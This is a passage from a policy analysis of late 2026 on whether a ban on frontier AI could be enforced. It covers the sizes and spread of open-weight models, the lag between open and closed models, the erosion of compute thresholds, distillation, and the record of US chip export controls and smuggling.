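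Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which appeared in August 2026, makes a good test because it is one of the largest models anyone can download. Programmers can round the usual two-byte (16-bit) weights to fewer bits to save space, which they call *quantisation*. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the model should take up

2.4 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.2 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of 1 gigabit per second moves 1.25 × 10⁸ bytes each second, so a copy would take 9,600 seconds, or 2 hours and 40 minutes.

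The real file is a little larger. vLLM (2026), a project that makes free software for running models, announced a 4-bit version in which the company Inferact had rounded only some of the layers. vLLM's hardware guide, *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, lists this version at about 1.45 terabytes, so copying it takes 3.2 hours. The rounding seems to do little harm. The 4-bit version solved 90.4% of a standard set of school mathematics problems and the 8-bit version solved 89.6%, a difference that is probably due to chance.

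Running the model is much harder. It uses only 95 billion of its weights for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so a machine must hold all the weights in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. An ordinary home computer has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. The smallest version comes from *Qwen3.8*, a guide by Unsloth, a company that compresses models for people to run themselves.

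| Version | File size | Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (full precision) | 4.9 terabytes | 10.9 hours | 24 Nvidia B300 chips |
| 8-bit | 2.5 terabytes | 5.5 hours | 16 B300 chips |
| 4-bit | 1.45 terabytes | 3.2 hours | 8 B300 chips |
| 1-bit | 0.4 terabytes | 53 minutes | A computer with at least 450 gigabytes of memory |

NVIDIA, which sells data-center hardware, says that deploying the model requires "data-center-scale" computing, but the table indicates a smaller requirement. Eight B300 chips fit in one server, which costs several hundred thousand dollars and draws roughly 14 kilowatts. A company could put it in an office basement with good cooling. The 20-megawatt threshold in S. 4214, Sanders's bill on data centers, is enough to power about 1,400 of these servers, so an inspector who looked only for sites of that size would miss a copy running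 on one server.

Some people can also run the model without a server. Apple began selling a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory in 2025, enough for the 1-bit version. But rounding that far significantly degrades the model. In Unsloth's figures for another large model, the smallest format had the same most likely next token as the original only 66% of the time. Someone with less memory can keep the weights on a disk and read them as they are needed. At 4 bits each, the 95 billion weights used for each token take up 47.5 gigabytes. A fast drive reads that in about seven seconds, so a 1,000-token answer could take nearly two hours.

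Another way is to connect several small machines. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*, and the download is about 1.56 terabytes. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* warns that most people can't run it on a MacBook. In an online discussion, *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, one user estimates that it needs about 21 H100 chips, or 16 linked desktop machines that Nvidia sells to developers. Another participant disputes the assumptions behind this estimate, but 16 such machines have about 2 terabytes of memory in total, so the model would fit.

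### The LLaMA leak and the copies of Qwen

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them directly with one another. Within another week a programmer had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. In June, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who later sponsored S. 2938, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had let the weights leak. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

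Meta had sent the files to many outsiders and needed all of them to keep the files secret, so no one had to hack into the company to get them. The case is therefore a better guide to the risks of sharing weights with trusted partners than to the risk of theft from a closed developer, whose weights may never leave its own servers.

When a developer publishes weights on purpose, others begin copying and altering them at once. Inferact had two compressed versions of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B ready on the day of its release. A day later DigitalOcean was selling access to the model (Skelton, 2026, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is now available on DigitalOcean Inference Engine*). NVIDIA (2026) published its own compressed version on 27 August, and a private user, dudeman2512, offers an 8-bit version (*Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B FP8*). If the Chinese government had told Alibaba in September to withdraw the model, Alibaba could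 have deleted only its own pages. Graham Webster makes the same point in Transpacifica, though he expects that developers might still take down official pages to show that they had complied.

Download counts give a rough idea of how widely models spread. Hugging Face runs the main site for sharing models, and its *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) covers 15 notable models from several countries that appeared there between mid-June and mid-July. Users downloaded them 4.3 million times in 30 days from the original pages alone. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Alibaba claimed over 700 million downloads for its Qwen family by January 2026, and Ding and Anderson report that Qwen ranks among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world.

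Download counts are a poor measure of how many people have a model. One company's servers may download the same file thousands of times, while a copy passed from one drive to another isn't counted. Most downloads are also of small models. But even a very cautious estimate leaves too many copies for the authorities to find. If only one in a hundred of those 4.3 million downloads left a lasting copy, and officials got 99% of these deleted, 430 copies would remain, and anyone who had one could make more.

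### The lag between open and closed models

A ban on releasing weights would matter most if open models stayed well behind the best models, which are closed. Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which no model was clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

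The measured lag depends on what counts as "clearly better". Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Each score is uncertain by several points, so the researchers recalculated the scores many times from random selections of the test results. They counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If they had required it to have the higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months.

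The average gap in score, eight points, allows a check. Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the frontier takes

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

to move eight points, which is closer to the stricter figure. Epoch AI gives two further reasons why its estimate may be too short: open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and leading companies do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts a size on the first problem. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it also notes that some private testers may have used hosting companies that ran the open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

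Cyber attacks worried officials more than any other danger in 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives AISI's first public estimate of that gap. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The open model GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

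An attempt on that network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model. The simulated network had no defenders, so the models might not do as well against a real company. AISI tested only a few networks and considers that comparison the weaker of the two.

| Measurement | Date | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | General | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
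| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The second row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses a different index and matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The Lyptus figure, from a study of 291 tasks, appears in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. The last two results are on Epoch AI's overview page, *Open-weight models*.

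These figures don't clearly show whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI's general gap grew slightly, from three months to four. AISI also warned that its result might not last, because two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances that open models had yet to match. Epoch AI's October figure of 6 to 7 months would fit a gap that had widened again, but it came from different tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together and found it the best open model yet at attacking software, but still far behind the leading American models.

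A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix flaws that attackers will soon be able to exploit.

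The lag suggests how much time one country could gain by banning development alone. Webster wrote in July that Chinese developers supplied practically all the up-to-date open models. If American companies had stopped development that month and Chinese developers had continued at the same pace, anyone could probably have downloaded a model as good as the best American one by early 2027. This estimate could be too early or too late. Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down without them. But they could also overtake American companies more easily once those companies had stopped, and some might then keep their best weights private, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship.

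### Frontier performance on a gaming computer

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that can run on one consumer graphics chip to match the best models of any size. It considered open models of up to 40 billion parameters. A model of that size takes up about 20 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which fits within the 32 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a video game chip that then cost under $2,500. On four measures, including difficult science questions and users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, these models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the Epoch AI page, developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

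The result reflects developers learning to train much smaller models, which fit on a home computer and do as well as the large ones on the same tests. The large models themselves don't shrink, and the Qwen model of August 2026 will always have 2.4 trillion parameters. A ban that targeted large models, or the servers that run them, would miss the smaller successors.

Some evidence suggests the trend has continued. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* describes an open model with 125 billion parameters that runs in 75 gigabytes of memory without a graphics chip, and claims that it outperforms Claude Opus 4.6. Unsloth had early access to the model and wants people to use its software, so the claim needs independent confirmation. The version that fits in 75 gigabytes is also heavily compressed. Its most likely next token matches the original's only 80% of the time, so it may well be worse than the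 model said to outperform Opus.

Small models can store fewer facts than large ones, and tests of a few hundred questions may not show how often a model fails at a job that takes days. A home computer also runs only one or a few copies at a time, which is enough to help a criminal write a program but not to replace a company's workforce. The trend is most worrying for harm that one user could do with one copy, such as making a biological weapon with its help.

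### How a compute threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold lets more through as training methods improve, and a simple formula gives the pace. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* every year, a capability that takes C₀ operations now will take

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

after *t* years. The time until it takes a tenth as much is log 10 ÷ log *g*. This is how long it takes for a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today, the threshold in S. 2938 and in China's draft, to need only 10²⁵, where the Sanders-Casar pause begins.

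Estimates of *g* range from about 3 to about 60. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and MIT studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a margin of error from 5 to 14 months. That is nearly a factor of 3 a year. A later Epoch AI analysis, based on its Capabilities Index, gives a factor of about 6. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, another LessWrong analysis, argues for a figure ten times higher.

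| Yearly improvement | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (14-month halving) | 3.9 years | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as training efficiency. In the discussion of the highest estimate, one participant points out that training compute used to be a good measure of what a capability cost. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shift some of that cost from training to use, so counting only training compute overstates the improvement for anyone paying for both. But a legal compute threshold also counts only training, so the larger figure may be the relevant one for legislators.

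Comparing individual models shows the effect without any estimate of *g*. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126 and took about twice the compute at which the Sanders-Casar pause begins. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The pause would have let Moonshot train Kimi K2.5, even though it is far better than GPT-4. The compute figures are estimates, but Kimi K2.5's true figure would have to be more than 70% higher to exceed the threshold.

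Defenders of thresholds can answer that by the time a capability takes little enough computing power to fall under a fixed limit, the best models are well ahead of it, and governments and companies have had time to adapt. This is a good reply only if the danger comes from being the first to have something, such as a new way to attack computers that nobody can yet defend against. Some capabilities may stay dangerous however good other models become. A reliable recipe for a new disease would be as deadly in 2030 as in 2027, unless better models had also led to a vaccine.

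The reply also assumes that somebody is still advancing the frontier, which a ban would prevent. Researchers could keep looking for efficient methods in experiments below the threshold, and each discovery would let them build something closer to the banned systems. But efficiency may improve more slowly under a ban. All the estimates come from years when companies had more and more chips for experiments and a strong reason to run them, and nobody has measured progress without either.

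Officials could lower the threshold each year to keep up. If *g* is 6, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. At the chip rents assumed earlier for the Sanders-Casar pause, a run of that size costs about $4 million, which many universities and thousands of companies could afford. Inspectors would have more suspects every year, and more of them would have harmless aims.

### Learning from another model's answers

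Distillation lets a developer improve a weaker model, the student, using only the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Two weeks after the LLaMA leak, researchers at Stanford published Alpaca, which they had made for less than $600 by further training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Alpaca often answered simple requests much as its teacher did, though it had not acquired all of the teacher's knowledge.

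The student's training barely registers as compute. A set of 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each comes to 10⁸ tokens. To train a model of 70 billion parameters on them once takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

while the original training of such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes 150,000 times as much. A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but officials would then have to find out where the answers came from.

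If the teacher is a closed model, its developer can look for customers who send suspicious numbers of questions. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter controls on China, so it is not a neutral source. If its claim is roughly right, it noticed the activity only after its models had given a great many answers. If the teacher is an open-weight model, the copier can run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see the questions.

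Distillation works best for abilities that the teacher model readily demonstrates in its answers. The Decoder suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 does poorly at attacking software but well on other tests. American companies restrict their models' answers about hacking, so a model trained on those answers would get few good examples. If this is correct, distillation would help open models less with the most dangerous abilities than with everyday ones, as long as closed developers keep refusing such requests. A ban that stopped frontier development would also stop the supply of better models to distill from.

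### Training runs at several sites

A ban on large training runs is easiest to enforce if each run occupies one big site, but some runs are already split between sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its best model of 2023, in several of its own data centers, and OpenAI also used multiple data centers to train GPT-4.5. These were still large, expensive buildings that belonged to well-known companies or their partners, so an inspector would have to visit several sites instead of one.

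Groups that train over the ordinary internet, with chips that belong to many different people, would be harder to find. So far they have worked on a much smaller scale. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model of 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, with contributors on three continents. In early 2026 another group did the same with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula these runs took

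6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations

and 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The second was eight times larger than the first, but it would have to grow another twentyfold to reach the Sanders-Casar pause and two hundredfold to reach the threshold in S. 2938. Neither group was trying to hide, and secrecy would probably have made the work slower. At present this kind of training is a small gap in a ban on frontier runs, though improving methods will make each such run worth more.

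### What a ban can reach after release

A government can still do a good deal to limit how people use a model after somebody has published the weights. Most users of the largest open models don't download them but send requests to a hosting company, as they would to the developer of a closed model. DigitalOcean, the cloud company that Skelton writes for, charges $2 for a million tokens of input to the big Qwen model and $6 for a million tokens of output. Someone who needs 10 million tokens of output a month therefore pays about $60 for them. If the law closed every host, the same person would need a server worth several hundred thousand dollars, or would have to wait much longer for the output.

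Hosting companies are easy to identify, have bank accounts and offices, and would rather drop one model than face prosecution. The same is true of websites that distribute weights and of large businesses that build products on those weights. China's draft export controls might affect hosting even without a ban on use. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) quotes the analyst Alex Colville, who thinks the paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies. A host in a country without a ban could still serve customers elsewhere, so a government enforcing a ban would also have to block the host's website or stop payments to it.

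Use on a very large scale is difficult to hide even for somebody who has the weights. In one of vLLM's tests, eight chips served 128 users at once, at about 18 tokens a second each. An organisation that wanted to run 100,000 copies of an AI worker at that speed would need

100,000 ÷ 128 × 8 = 6,250 chips,

or perhaps half as many with better software. With their servers, 6,250 such chips use about 11 megawatts, as much as a small town. A power company would know about such a site, and so would whoever sold the chips.

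A few copies on a private server show no such signs. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could afford a server, and a ban would hardly slow them once the weights were public. Running a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 each year because of competition, better chips and better methods. If that continues, a task that costs $100,000 to run in 2026 will cost between $1,000 and $4,000 in 2028, and a site that once needed 11 megawatts may need too little power for anyone to notice.

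## The enforcement record on AI chips and data centers

To stop people from building a stronger model, a government has to act before the model is trained, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. Hardware is the easiest thing to control at that stage, so most proposals for a ban limit chips and data centers. No country has tried this on its own developers. The closest real-world test is the United States' effort, since October 2022, to keep its best AI chips out of China.

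### Few manufacturers and visible power

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, one layer at a time. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells lithography machines that use it. Each machine costs roughly $200 million. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's leading AI chips, which companies such as Nvidia design. The chips also need very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. If a few governments cooperated, they could find out who bought most new AI chips. They would have less control over chips already sold, which keep working for years.

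Simple arithmetic shows how large a site an inspector would be looking for. A training run takes

t = C ÷ (n × p × u)

seconds, where C is the training compute, n the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip and u the share of that speed that the developer gets in practice. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for the H100, 10,000 of these chips reach 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

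or about 290 days.

| H100 chips | Power, with servers and cooling | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as about 115,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the substation and extensive cooling equipment it needs. A developer who can wait most of a year needs only 14 megawatts, which many ordinary data centers use. Inspectors could easily find such a building, but they couldn't tell from its power bill what was running inside. Newer chips make the problem worse. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, introduced in 2024, are more than twice as fast as the H100, so 10,000 of them could do the same work in only about four months.

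### American chip rules from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries*, a law firm's article published on Mondaq at the time, predicted that the rules would take a lot of resources to enforce and that BIS would soon have to change them.

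Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the US export limits, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened those limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, the 2023 revision also extended the restrictions to Middle Eastern countries and to Chinese companies' operations abroad. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May.

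Trump then changed course several times. His officials stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, despite objections from the Republican head of the House China committee (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*). In August Trump said that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China*, 2025). In December he approved sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% fee. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse export licences for such chips with case-by-case review. Under one of the conditions, an exporter could send China at most half as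 many units of a product as it shipped to American users (Federal Register, 2026).

The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November 2026 (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). The chips were H200s and AMD's equivalent, each at least as fast as an H100. Together in a single cluster, they could have performed 10²⁶ operations in just over three days. About 30% were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military.

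Hardly any of these chips reached China. A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Beijing was restricting purchases of the H200, according to an Nvidia filing described in Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). For part of 2026, then, China's government was doing more than the US government to keep these chips out of China. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

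### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. The 2023 rule banned sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether that included renting out time on the chips. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

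The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get a quarter of its AI computing capacity through remote access at the end of 2026 and a third a year later, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Singh also cites a social media post in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. Even if it is true, it doesn't prove smuggling, because the companies could have rented the chips abroad.

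BIS released a rule against such renting on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes two main parts. First, anyone who sends advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now needs a licence, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports the shipment. Second, a data center outside the United States needs a licence for its chips if it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Centers that already do so must get a licence within 90 days to continue. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also covers chips for the United Arab Emirates, except in deals between approved parties.

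The limit on rented power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the limit corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need just over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power to run finished models or do experiments without triggering the rule, but not enough for a frontier training run. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The abandoned rule of January 2025 would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

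BIS may not have the legal power to enforce all of this. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it regulate rented computing, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale infers from BIS's support that officials thought they needed such a law. BIS now also says that the 2023 rule always covered chips whose main remote user was Chinese. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this will surprise many companies, which had relied on how BIS enforced the rule at the time, and a court might side with them.

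The day after the rule came out, Beijing's Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). China's control over critical minerals gives it a strong means of retaliation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain under which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying those minerals. But when reporters raised export controls again on 23 November, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said only that China had already made its position clear (Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*). The trade truce runs until 10 January, and Beijing may not want to commit to a response before then.

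### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, used public evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If they were all H100s in one place, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 290 days on 10,000 chips and three weeks on 140,000. But the chips went to many buyers, few of whom could have done a run of that size with their share.

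The *Financial Times* concluded in July 2025, from sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If a chip with its share of the server costs $50,000, that is 20,000 chips in a quarter, or 80,000 a year at that rate. This rough figure is within the think tank's range and somewhat below its middle estimate, as one would expect, because it includes only the trade that reporters could trace.

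The Institute for Progress expected smuggling to supply 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, far less than renting would, according to The Business Times, which does not explain how the forecast was made. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that on 1 December 2026 he conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. He gave no number that would narrow the estimates.

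Commerce approved 879,000 chips in six months, more than six times the middle estimate of a year's smuggling. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered them all, the approvals would have done far more than smuggling to relieve China's shortage.

### Prosecutions and penalties

Prosecutors have brought cases of very different sizes:

| Date | Case | Sum involved | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Three men in Singapore, over false statements about where servers would go | About $390 million | Fraud charges |
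| November 2025 | Four people in Florida | Nearly $4 million in payments from China | Charges |
| December 2025 | A Texas company and its owner | At least $160 million | Guilty pleas |
| March 2026 | Three people associated with the server maker Super Micro | About $2.5 billion in server sales | Charges |

At $50,000 a chip, the Texas case involved about 3,200 chips, or 2% of the think tank's middle estimate of how many entered China in 2024. The Super Micro case could involve about 50,000. If prosecutors prove it, one supply route would account for much of that estimate, and the true total might be near the top of the think tank's range.

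The largest open question is whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. It bought more than $4.8 billion of them in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), or nearly 100,000 chips at the same price. American investigators opened their case in 2024, and officials checked one of the company's sites in June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to it. Commerce didn't put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. A developer could finish several frontier training runs in two years, so enforcers of a ban would have to move much faster.

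BIS's fines grew from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. This growth is weak evidence about enforcement on AI chips, because the largest settlements in that account concern chipmaking equipment, design software and car electronics. One of them, for $252 million with the equipment maker Applied Materials, seems to account for almost all of the $258 million that BIS imposed in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year.

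### The size of the enforcement staff

BIS has fewer than 200 special agents to enforce all American export controls, about a dozen of them abroad. These figures come from The Atlantic, as cited by the partisan site RedState in *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Three or four of the agents at a time were reportedly guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left the department in 18 months. The department says it has increased the number of agents but gives no figures.

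For 2027, the administration asked Congress for 290 more agents and for more than 65 export control officers abroad, up from 25, at a cost of $152 million (Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*). BIS's total budget would rise from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The figure of 25 officers doesn't match The Atlantic's figure of a dozen agents, perhaps because one is a count of posts and the other of people.

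These sums are small for the task. At the chip rental prices assumed earlier, a single run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, nearly as much as the whole expansion in agents and officers. A government that took a ban seriously could afford several times as many inspectors. Finding people with the right skills would be harder, since AI companies pay them more.

Foreign governments can help with some of the enforcement. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures but used only 1% of its chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Companies often order chips through Singapore that ship directly to another country, so the difference alone is not evidence of smuggling. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government knows exactly how data centers in Singapore use their chips, and offered to help American officials check.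 But Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, and it can inspect only what is on its own territory.

AI chips may eventually report their own locations. In November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its location-tracking technology, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make such tracking a legal requirement (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Tracking would show that a chip was in Malaysia, for example, but not who was using it over the internet or whether they were training a model.

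### China's own chips

China can replace only some of the American chips it is denied. According to the Tom's Hardware article, Huawei's supplier would make about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2025, while American companies planned to install over 14 million AI processors. The 200,000 figure was based on output staying at its 2024 level. An Ascend 910B is roughly a third as fast as an H100, so 200,000 of them would equal about 65,000 H100s.

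Output has almost certainly grown since. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its better 910C chips in 2026. China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Huawei chips, which shows that developers no longer need Nvidia chips to train a sizeable model. Controls on lithography machines and memory still limit the number and quality of chips Huawei's suppliers can make, but they don't stop production. When BIS released the November rule, shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9%, while those of the developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6%. Investors evidently expected the rule to make Chinese developers buy more domestic chips and to leave them worse off.

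### What the controls achieved

The controls seem to have left Chinese developers short of computing power. The largest known Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, while Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese companies also asked for 3.4 million American chips and tried to reserve capacity abroad before the November rule, which suggests they did not have enough.

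Yet their best open models trail the American frontier by only four to seven months on most measures. If training compute decided everything, the gap would be much wider. With a twenty-fifth of the compute, and methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, a developer should be

log 25 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.8 years

behind. With threefold yearly improvement it would be 2.9 years behind, and even the highest published estimate, sixtyfold, gives more than nine months.

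Several things may explain the difference. Chinese developers can learn from American research and from the answers of American models, which takes little compute. They may also have trained on rented chips that outsiders' estimates miss. And test scores overstate how well some open models do real work. A chip shortage also limits how many customers a company can serve and how many ideas its researchers can try, which test scores don't measure.

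Nobody knows what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. If they would have matched or passed American developers, the controls achieved a great deal. The record is also a poor test of what a strict and steady policy could do, because the rules were never applied consistently for long. American companies sold China chips just below the limits in the first year, the United States mostly tolerated Chinese companies renting chips abroad until November 2026, and Trump twice reopened sales that officials had blocked.

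Huang argues that the controls backfire by protecting Huawei from competition in China, where it can grow until it competes with Nvidia worldwide. He has an obvious interest in selling to China, whose AI market he has valued at $50 billion. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 also suggest that it would favour Chinese chips even if Washington allowed every sale. But Huang may be right that the controls speed up China's shift to its own chips. That would be a serious problem for a worldwide ban, which is easiest to enforce while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all the chips. Once China makes enough good chips, nobody can enforce a ban through the supply chain without Beijing's help.

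### Denying chips to a rival and restraining one's own companies

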